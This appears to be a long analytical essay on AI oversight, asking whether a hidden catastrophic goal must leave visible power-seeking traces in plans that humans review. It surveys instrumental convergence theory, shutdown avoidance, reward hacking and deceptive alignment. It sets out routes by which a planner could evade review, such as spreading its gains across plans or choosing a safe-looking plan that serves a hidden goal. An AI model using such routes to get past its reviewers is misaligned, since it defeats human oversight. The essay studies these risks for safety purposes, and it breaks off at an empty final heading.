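# Does instrumental convergence mean that a catastrophic hidden goal must leave detectable traces in an AI's plans?

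## Judging an AI's plan without knowing what the AI wants

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals find the same means useful and so tend to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. For example, a surgeon and a novelist want different things from their working lives, but money helps both. For AI systems, the usual examples of these convergent means are power, resources, continued operation and freedom from correction.

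Writers on AI safety have mostly used the instrumental convergence thesis to warn that an AI with a harmless-looking goal may still have reason to take resources and resist shutdown. The thesis also suggests a safety test. Suppose every goal leading to catastrophe (a large and lasting loss of humanity's ability to get what it wants, including extinction) requires power. People could then search an AI's proposals for signs of power-gathering without knowing what the AI wants. The test's success depends on whether a catastrophic goal must leave such signs in a plan or only tends to.

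### Plans, reviewers and hidden goals

The test requires the planner to submit a plan for approval, describing the steps and their expected effects, before anyone carries out any of it. Much of the older discussion of advanced AI was instead about a single agent that forms its own plans, keeps them to itself and acts on them. In February 2023, Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed an alternative he called the open agency model.

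In an open agency, people state a task in a prompt, and several generative models, broadly similar to today's language models, each write plans for it. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use these assessments to choose one. Most proposals are discarded. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, on a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler intends this for large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. He considers it unnecessary for driving a car, where decisions come too fast and a single agent does well enough.

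The model divides roles but doesn't limit the ability of whatever fills them. The system that writes the plans could be arbitrarily capable, so it may be far more capable than the people who read them.

A modest version of plan review already exists. *Osprey* (2025) describes a framework for AI agents in the control systems of a particle accelerator. The software writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and the operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine. These operators know their accelerator well enough to recognise most of what a plan would do to it, but review is harder when the reviewers can't understand how a plan works.

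Drexler expects the structure itself to remove much of the danger. Open-ended goals, he writes, "may motivate secret plans to gain power", whereas limited tasks come with limits on time and money. His more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further, arguing that bounded tasks do not give rise to convergent instrumental goals at all, because a system that has to finish a job within budget does better by using fewer resources. He grants that analyses of instrumental convergence are often right about systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he disputes that high capability brings such goals with it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people do not have to trust entities smarter than themselves.

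This is a good reply for the assigned task, but it is weaker against a planner that has a goal of its own. A budget constrains the agents that execute the plan, but it doesn't show why the planner proposed this plan rather than one of the many others that would have fit the same budget. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* addresses that worry by using competing planners and independent critics, which would have to share an improper goal before they could collude. But this protects people only if some critic can see what is wrong with a bad plan, or if people have a test that works even when nobody can.

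Human readers may not see it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that human oversight will become the bottleneck, because the common methods for training models to behave well rely on people judging outputs, and those outputs may exceed what people understand. Drexler says the systems that execute a plan must be able to read it as a series of actions, but he makes only a qualified version of this claim for humans, and he would consider rejecting a badly explained plan. That rule helps with obscure plans, but it helps less when every step is clear and the combined effect is not. For example, a technician can follow each instruction in a chemical synthesis without knowing what the product does in the body.

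A reader's confidence in a plan can also change without a matching change in their ability to evaluate it, or the reverse, even when the plan is simple enough for them to understand. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, measured how much people trusted a language model's plans, on a seven-point scale, and how accurately they judged whether the plans were good. Explanations from the model improved participants' accuracy but barely changed their trust. Letting the model refine its plan showed some potential to raise trust but did not improve accuracy. The study tested ordinary mistakes by planners that, at the time, often got simple tasks wrong, so it is weak evidence about how people would judge a superhuman plan with a concealed purpose.

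People may give a planner a task without knowing its final goal because of how developers make these systems. In reinforcement learning, a standard technique, developers do not write a goal into the system. They run it on a task, score the results and adjust it so that it scores better. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two ways this goes wrong. In reward misspecification, the score fails to capture what the developers meant. For example, developers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for collecting points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. In goal misgeneralization, the score is fine, but the system learns a tendency that is useful only in training. For example, a system that had to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to collect shields, and it kept collecting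 them where there were no monsters.

Neither example involves deceit. The developers noticed the behaviour because it was odd and visible on screen. Bales and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development but becomes dangerous once it is in use. In that case, the developers might notice nothing until it is too late. From here on, a hidden goal means any final goal that shapes the planner's choice of plan and is unknown to the plan's reviewers, whether or not the planner is concealing it.

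*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost any goal could lead to catastrophe through the instrumental goals it creates, such as gaining resources or surviving, because people may stand in the way of these. If so, reviewers cannot protect themselves by looking only for a list of malicious goals, since even a goal that sounds harmless, such as counting grains of sand, could be dangerous.

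### Instrumental convergence

One of the idea's two standard sources is *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His running example was a chess-playing robot. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a powerful chess robot without very careful design would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It could do all this without disliking people, because it can't play chess when switched off, and more computing power and energy would let it play more or better chess. He told the audience "I don't care what the goal is", since the same reasoning applies to goals other than chess.

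Omohundro's list included self-improvement, self-protection, keeping the system's goals from being changed, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He later condensed the case for self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its most quoted form. He wrote that certain things raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five categories. An agent that continues to exist can keep working for its goal (self-preservation), but it will do so only if it still has that goal (goal-content integrity). Better reasoning and more information improve its decisions (cognitive enhancement). Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what it values (technological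 perfection), and resources supply the inputs (resource acquisition). The four convergent means named at the start largely overlap with these categories. Freedom from correction, for example, is goal-content integrity in practice. Power, the most general of the four, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, a definition that later formal work has made precise.

Bostrom presented convergence as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligent system would do. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Convergence lets us predict some of its behaviour from the means that nearly any goal would call for, "even if we know virtually nothing" about its final goals. Only convergence helps with a planner that has a hidden goal, because we can't infer the goal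 from its design and nobody copied it from a brain.

He warned that knowing an agent will seek resources does not tell anyone how it will seek them. A superintelligence might use methods that would not readily occur to a human, and might even exploit physical phenomena that nobody has yet discovered. A plan could therefore contain a sign of power-gathering that its readers fail to recognize.

### From convergence to a check

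The informal hope is that catastrophic goals require power and that gaining power is visible in a plan. If so, a plan that gains the AI no power is safe, whatever the AI wants.

A goal-agnostic check of an AI's plan would not depend on knowing or guessing the AI's final goal. A customs officer who scans luggage for guns makes a similar check, since the scan works the same way whatever the traveller intends. If the scan finds no gun, the officer can rule out a shooting, because a gun is a necessary condition for one. The officer cannot rule out a poisoning or any other harm that doesn't require a gun.

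Customs officers also let some guns through, such as a rifle that a hunter declares and has a licence for. Reviewers need to make a similar allowance for plans, since very few useful things can be done without resources. A plan for a factory includes land, money, electricity and staff. These are among the plan's permitted effects, the effects that its reviewers know of and accept, including the resources openly requested in it. The reviewers check for traces, which are steps or effects that gather convergent means beyond what the stated task needs. Permanent control of the regional power grid would be a trace in a plan for a shoe factory. It is harder to classify in a plan to modernise the grid, because the reviewers would need to know a good deal about grids to say how much control the job requires.

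Such a check is appealing because it is easier for reviewers than fully understanding the plan. They only have to establish who ends up with what and whether the task explains it, without working out why the plan succeeds or what the AI wants. This is still demanding when the plan is beyond human comprehension.

The answer depends on whether convergence is guaranteed, and neither founding text says it is. Omohundro wrote of "almost all goals" and described odd cases in which a system would want to change its own goals. Bostrom wrote of what is likely for many agents over a wide range of situations, and noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Bales and colleagues explain that the thesis is limited to a "wide variety" of goals because convergent means are less helpful for some, such as the goal of doing nothing. More recently, *The Veto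 Variable* (2026) argues that the human power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI independently of its goal. It cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. The paper therefore uses the convergence literature only to support a claim about what is typical.

If most of the goals an AI might have would lead it to seek power, people have grounds for concern, and a few exceptions hardly matter. Exceptions matter much more in a safety check, where people infer that an AI is not dangerous because its plan shows no power-seeking. A single exception can then lead to the catastrophe the check was meant to prevent. If nine in ten catastrophic goals left traces, a plan without traces would be somewhat reassuring, but the check would still miss the tenth goal.

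The check draws on the instrumental convergence thesis but has the advantage that it need not cover harmless goals. An AI that wants to do nothing is an exception to the thesis but not a problem for the check, because that AI threatens nobody. The check does require that every catastrophic goal would make certain steps useful to the AI, and that those steps would show in its plan. Omohundro and Bostrom did not argue for this claim, so it needs a separate argument.

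## What instrumental convergence claims, and how much has been proved

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis moves from what would help with many goals to what many agents are likely to pursue. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds a stronger one, which arguments about catastrophe need:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
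- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

### Why useful means may go unpursued

Goal Realization is the easiest of these claims to accept, although Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but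 he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail.

Some people reply that gaining power would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. The convergence thesis is supposed to hold without such assumptions.

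Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a further argument about how far agents would go in pursuing their goals. Thorstad pursues money, for example, in that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people pursue money in ways that greatly harm others, and very few seek control over all of humanity, partly because most people find it unappealing.

People who defend the catastrophic claim often argue that developers will deploy misaligned AI systems, with goals that people would not want, and that these systems will seek power at humanity's expense. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but this gives it no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument needs AI systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that it outweighs the harm. He doubts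 that known training failures show anything so extreme, because many of the examples come from very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, now an old language model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about a planner with a hidden goal because, as Thorstad himself notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by saying so.

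A goal-agnostic check doesn't depend on how common catastrophic goals are. Reviewers who use it suppose that the planner may have such a goal and ask what its plan would then have to contain, so most of Thorstad's doubts about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit don't affect the check. The bank example still does, because the check fails if even one planner with a catastrophic goal has a reason not to use a useful means.

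### The power theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the thesis using Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action determines, possibly with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted.

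An optimal agent behaves so as to collect the largest possible total of discounted reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do this across many reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

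For example, suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, so the formula gives the average of one random number, which is 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose the state with the larger reward. The average of the larger of two such numbers is 2/3, so the agent has more power with this choice than in the dead end.

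These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal considered is being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that would hold for any starting reward function, and they got one by permuting rewards. A permutation reassigns a reward function's values among the states. In their sense, an action is better for "most" goals if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour that action as favour the alternative.

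The proof pairs reward functions by permuting their rewards. Suppose going right leads to a region with all the options of the region on the left, under different labels, and perhaps some extra ones. Whenever a reward function favours going left, we can swap the rewards of the matching states to get one that favours going right. Different left-favouring functions give different right-favouring ones, so left-favouring functions can't be the majority.

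Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. In many models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on lets it reach many states where it could remain indefinitely. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown for most reward functions. For example, most reward functions in Pac-Man make it better not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

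### A small example

Suppose a far-sighted agent can shut down now, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and then settle permanently in either A or B. It cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes:

| Ranking, best first | Best choice now |
|---|---|
| A, B, S | Stay on |
| A, S, B | Stay on |
| B, A, S | Stay on |
| B, S, A | Stay on |
| S, A, B | Shut down |
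| S, B, A | Shut down |

The agent does better by staying on under four of the six rankings. It doesn't have to dislike shutdown. With the ranking A, S, B, it would prefer shutdown to B, but it stays on because it can still reach A. The result depends on the agent being far-sighted. An agent that cares only about the next state would compare S with still being on, and neither has an advantage when we permute the rewards.

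Swapping S with A turns each ranking that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and so does swapping S with B. Together, the two swaps produce all four rankings that favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli generalised this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). When there are more ways to redirect an agent away from shutdown, a larger share of goals favours avoiding it. In a toy environment where the earlier theorem put that share at no less than half, they proved it was at least three-quarters. They also extended the result beyond optimal agents to any decision-maker whose choices we can redirect by changing its goal in this way.

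Adding options makes exceptions rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the agent could settle in any of 999 places by staying on, S would still come first in one of every thousand rankings. If reviewers see that a plan lets the AI shut down on time, the rankings that fit the plan are exactly those with S at the top. To rule out a catastrophic goal, reviewers would need to know that none of those rankings represents one, and the theorem doesn't cover which outcomes are bad for people.

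An agent that already knows which outcome it wants may also do best by choosing a move that gives it less power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move keeps three final outcomes within reach and another keeps only two of the three. When rewards are random, the first move gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3). But it is a longer route to the two outcomes that both moves can reach, so the second move is better for two-thirds of goals.

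Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal agents that see the whole state of the world, whereas real learned systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of it. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they present the claim that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others as a conjecture. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which ties catastrophe to the pursuit of power, also goes beyond the theorem, as do later proposals to penalise AI systems for gaining power.

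### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. His first complaint, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorem most naturally supports the claim that an AI with goals that would disempower humanity is likely to resist shutdown. This doesn't show that AI systems are likely to have such goals. Power in Turner's sense means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that power to save the whales.

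This objection matters less for plan review than for general arguments about AI risk. Reviewers want to know what agents with catastrophic goals would do, so a claim about how those agents respond to shutdown is relevant to them. But the claim is only about what is likely, and it covers shutdown rather than everything a plan might contain.

In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the same theorem then implies that most goals favour going there. In the small example, if we replaced S with four dreaming states, A and B would be two of six possible outcomes, and two-thirds of the rankings would have a dreaming state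 at the top.

Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with an awkward choice. If they accept that AI systems would go to Dreamland, they have found an easy way to make AI safe. If they say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dreaming states as much the same, they can no longer predict behaviour by counting states, because the number of states depends on how we chose to describe the world. He has some sympathy with the second answer. Whether two outcomes should count as separate depends on which differences the agent cares about, and this is information about its goal.

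His remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about it from what it would do with its values shuffled. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Some permutation of his values ranks robbery higher, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point, noting that their count gives every permutation equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

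Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer by including training in the model. They consider all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved the same as one that wanted to reach the end. Training doesn't constrain the rewards these goals assign to states the agent never visited, so we can permute those rewards and the resulting goals will still fit the training behaviour. If the agent then meets a new situation with n suitable places to settle besides shutdown, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With two places, this is two-thirds, as in the small example.

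The answer holds only if training does not settle what the agent values in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the goals that fit its training, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Thorstad argues that broad training narrows the range of likely mistakes. If he is right, a random draw is a poor model of a modern system's goals.

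### What follows if the goal is random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random, and asks what would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. In a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her current desires, and acts that give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement.

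The bias towards options that lead to more later choices is close to the result in the small example, where staying on is favoured because it leaves two outcomes open. Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play, even though it may kill her.

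He also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. He considers the bias towards preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

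A less prominent result of Gallow's matters more for plan review. If Sia can care about which act she performs as well as its outcome, infinitely many desires would make any given act the best one available. If she has three acts to choose from and her desires are random, each act has at least a one-in-four chance of being the best. So any act, however modest, is the best choice for some goals, but Gallow's proof doesn't establish whether any of those goals is catastrophic.

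*The Veto Variable* accepts that Gallow's analysis yields no bias towards survival, but derives resistance to shutdown in another way. If a goal requires the AI to keep operating for some time, then shutting it down earlier makes the goal harder to achieve. This follows from the goal itself, so the argument doesn't depend on counting goals. It is sound for goals of this kind, but it doesn't cover a goal that the AI can achieve within the operating time its reviewers have already agreed to.

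Tarsney (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis than Thorstad or Gallow. He models an agent's position as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He asks what an agent with a random goal would choose if it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

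If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. The choice isn't certain, because the agent's favourite lottery may be available in both. Tarsney shows that under a stricter condition, every agent will choose the more powerful position unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. The condition is that this position extends the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can do at least slightly better whatever it wants. Extra money, energy or computing power may come close to meeting this condition.

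A check that works without knowing the AI's goal needs a result like this, with no exceptions, but Tarsney concedes that real options are rarely related in this way, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Plan review itself creates such a tradeoff, because a planner that includes an unexplained attempt to gain power in its plan risks having the plan rejected.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, which is happy with every outcome but one, prefers the first position, where it is certain to get what it wants, to the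 second, where its probability of doing so is five-sixths. A "hard to please" agent, which wants only one outcome, prefers the second position because it gives that outcome a probability of a half instead of a third. So no ranking of these two positions by power can predict an agent's choice unless we know something about its goal.

The difficulty is smaller for an agent that could get absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For any goal, having that power is at least nearly as good as being in any other position. Tarsney therefore expects it to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they would have to give up a lot to try or already expect to do well without it. He expects the thesis to be much less predictive in a world with many competing powers, where no one has a realistic chance of so much control.

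He adds that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he thinks they must be at least partly rivals for power.

### A model of resources

An earlier model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), covers resources directly. It divides the universe into regions. The agent can spend resources in any region, and some actions there yield more resources than they use. The agent judges outcomes by adding up how much it values the state of each region. We can think of humanity as living in a region that the agent doesn't care about.

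They prove that if resources from the human region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, and taking them yields at least as much as it uses, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the human region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the human region. In their toy version, regions are strings of bits, and the agent can burn a bit to get energy, which it uses to set other bits to 1. When it is indifferent to the human region and has enough bits to set elsewhere, it burns every bit in the human region except perhaps one.

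Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a conclusion about every optimal strategy, whereas Turner's result covers most goals, but theirs is this strong because they assume that more resources would help the agent. A goal that the agent can fully achieve with what it already has doesn't meet this condition. They say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also assume that the agent can find the best strategy without limits on its computation and that it stands outside the world it acts on. Their model is most useful against the suggestion that a powerful AI would leave people alone because there is more energy in space, since an agent that can profitably take resources from both Earth and space has no reason to take them from only one.

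### Most goals or most plans

All of these results are about goals. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, made a claim about plans, which is easily confused with these results and at first seems better suited to plan review. Suppose we pick a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, and we know only that it would succeed at some extremely hard task, such as running a fast emulation of a human brain. Bensinger claimed that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view the danger comes from the task, and it would exist even if the planner had no hidden goal.

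Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence, to distinguish it from instrumental convergence, which concerns what most goals would lead an agent to do. Success-conditioned convergence concerns what most successful plans for a hard task would involve. He argues that both depend on how the planner selects plans, not only on facts about the world.

The world determines which plans would work and how much less likely the safe ones are to succeed, a difference Turner calls the alignment tax. But a planner that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose differently from one that rejects dangerous plans and accepts a lower chance of success. Picking plans at random, with a preference for short ones, is another way to select them, and we would need a reason to think that a real AI does anything similar. We would also need a reason to think that Turner's theorems on instrumental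 convergence apply to a real AI, since they cover only planners whose choices depend on their goals in a particular way.

One commenter replied that even if this is true in principle, the counting argument could still be the best rough explanation. Someone who closes a sliding door between two containers of gas, hoping to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, will fail because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device could track the particles and move the door at the right moments, but that is not a real objection to the explanation. The commenter argued that pointing out that a planner could select differently is not enough to show that AI is unlike the gas, but did not insist that the two are alike. Turner partly agreed, and allowed that how much the planner's selection matters may depend on the task and the size of the alignment tax.

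A planner with a hidden goal chooses its plan deliberately rather than at random. If it knows what its reviewers look for, it can search for the rare plan that serves its goal and still passes. The fact that most successful plans look dangerous would not protect the reviewers, because they would be reading one chosen to look safe.

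## The argument from convergence to traces, premise by premise

A reviewer who clears a plan because it gathers no power is assuming that catastrophes come from gathering power. Alex Turner, the lead author of the power theorem, published the closest earlier version of this assumption under the forum name TurnTrout, in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020). The conjecture is that unaligned goals "tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies" because agents have incentives to seek power. An optimal policy is a best way for an agent to pursue its goal, and Turner calls a goal unaligned if at least one optimal policy for a far-sighted agent would do something people don't want.

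Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. Almost anything could be a catastrophe for an agent with some goal. For example, tying a shoe would be one for an agent that valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied a shoe. But he thinks most human catastrophes, like an asteroid strike, would also be catastrophes for agents with quite different goals. Human values are complicated, but people's ability to satisfy them is less fragile, because with energy, time, resources and competence they can usually build something they value.

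He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people's long-term ability to get what they want remains fairly high while they still control the future, so a catastrophe must involve a loss of control. The second is that, realistically, an agent has reason to take control from people only to gain power for its own goal. A catastrophe would therefore involve an agent seeking power.

The argument is weakest where it infers that if people lose control, someone else must have taken it. An asteroid strike could end people's control of the future without giving it to anyone, and so could an AI's plan.

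Turner drew a conclusion from the conjecture that is much like the hope behind plan review. If designers discourage an agent from gaining power, it has no incentive to damage people's ability to get what they want, and it will preserve that ability "without even knowing who we are or what we want". Both approaches use power as a stand-in so that nobody has to specify the unknown goals, which are people's goals in Turner's approach and the agent's in plan review. Turner would change what the agent wants by adding a penalty for gaining power, while reviewers leave the planner as it is and reject some of its plans.

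### What "tend to" leaves out

Turner lists several exceptions to the conjecture. A goal that an agent achieves best by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal, which values harm to people for its own sake, is catastrophic, but not because of an incentive to seek power. An AI might also cause a catastrophe for other reasons, such as by mismanaging a power grid in a way that sets off a nuclear war. Turner considers a single capable AI and sets aside the wider effects of many developers deploying such agents.

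An AI that wants people dead for its own sake still has to find a way to kill them, and if every way requires power, its plan will contain a trace. The goal of doing nothing is not always harmless. A commenter on the post pointed out that giving this goal to a system that protects the Earth from asteroids could be catastrophic.

Another commenter, Joe Collman, objected to the conjecture's wording. He compared it to the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That claim is true, but it doesn't mean they would tend to live if they had oxygen. Similarly, power-seeking could be the reason unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe, and catastrophe could still follow without it. Collman suggested a stronger wording, based on one of Turner's replies: if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, that is because of power-seeking. He worried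 that readers would accept the weak version and then rely on conclusions that only the strong one supports.

Turner later gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, he thought an idealised version of his penalty had an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe.

The moon comparison also applies to plan review. A person on the moon with an oxygen mask but no pressure suit would still die, and an agent prevented from gathering power could still cause a catastrophe. The conjecture is about the policy an agent would choose if nobody restricted it. If reviewers reject every plan that gathers power, the planner falls back on its best remaining plan, which the conjecture doesn't cover.

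Turner saw this problem in earlier proposals for limiting an AI's impact. He compared them to tripwires. Designers hope that the agent can't do much damage without setting one off, but the agent still looks for a way around them. He thought that penalising power would avoid the problem if the conjecture is true, because an agent that gains little power would not cause a catastrophe. Plan review relies on the same claim, but the planner still has its original reason to look for a way around the review.

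### The five premises

For the absence of traces to rule out a catastrophe, reviewers need an argument with no "tend to" in it. Call a hidden goal catastrophic if the planner would bring about a catastrophe by successfully pursuing it. The strict argument has five premises:

- Motive: every catastrophic hidden goal gives the planner a reason to gather convergent means, such as power, resources, continued operation or freedom from correction.
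- Need: the catastrophe cannot happen unless the planner gathers some of these means.
- Excess: what it must gather goes beyond what the plan openly asks for and what the stated task needs.
- Place: it gathers this excess through the plan under review, and not through an earlier plan, a later one or some other route.
- Visibility: a reviewer who doesn't know the goal can recognise the gathering for what it is.

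Suppose that a plan would bring about the catastrophe that a hidden goal calls for. By Need, the planner must gather convergent means. By Excess, some of them go beyond the task, and by Place, the steps that gather them are in this plan. Those steps are a trace, and by Visibility the reviewer can recognise it. In short:

catastrophic plan → gathering → excess → trace in the plan → recognisable trace

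If every arrow holds without exception, a plan that contains no trace a reviewer could recognise will not bring about the catastrophe. To rely on this contrapositive, reviewers also have to search well enough to find any trace they could recognise.

This derivation doesn't use Motive. Once we grant Need, a catastrophic plan must gather convergent means, so we don't have to ask whether the planner has a reason to gather them. But Motive is the only one of the five that the instrumental convergence thesis directly supports, and it is easy to mistake for Need. Nearly every burglar would find a car useful, but a burglar who lives next door doesn't need one because he can walk.

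Evidence for Need would have to come from facts about the world, not from a survey of goals. Turner's later essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, gives an example of the kind of fact that could support it. He imagines standing in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. He has only a few minutes there, so he can't eat both, whatever he wants and however he thinks. Similarly, if every way to succeed at some task were dangerous, the task would be dangerous whoever planned it. Need has to be a fact of this kind about every route to every catastrophe. To establish it, people would have to study pathogens, weapons and power grids. A single decisive harm that needed no earlier build-up of power would refute it.

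Need is true by definition for some catastrophes. An AI can't take permanent control of the world, for example, without gaining power. Human extinction is different, because it can happen without the AI gaining any power.

Excess can fail even when the catastrophe requires resources. A short-term or limited goal may need no more than the task already provides, and the permitted effects may already serve other hidden goals. In either case, the planner can ask openly for everything it needs.

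The premise about place can fail when an AI spreads its gains over several plans. For example, a plan to automate a port could leave the AI as the only operator who understands the cranes. A later plan could use that position without gathering anything new, and a reviewer who saw only the later plan would find no trace. Reviewers can partly solve this by keeping a record of what earlier plans gave the AI and judging new plans against it, but the record won't include anything the AI gains outside the review process.

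Need and Visibility are also in tension. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that a general strategy such as acquiring resources is unlikely to have a better alternative, while a specific strategy such as mining them with pickaxes may well have one. So Need is most plausible when "convergent means" covers resources of every kind. But nearly every useful plan acquires some resources, so reviewers would then have to judge how much is too much. Checking a plan against a short list of items such as weapons, data centres and bank accounts would be easier, but a planner could also more easily do without everything on the list.

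### From most goals to every plan

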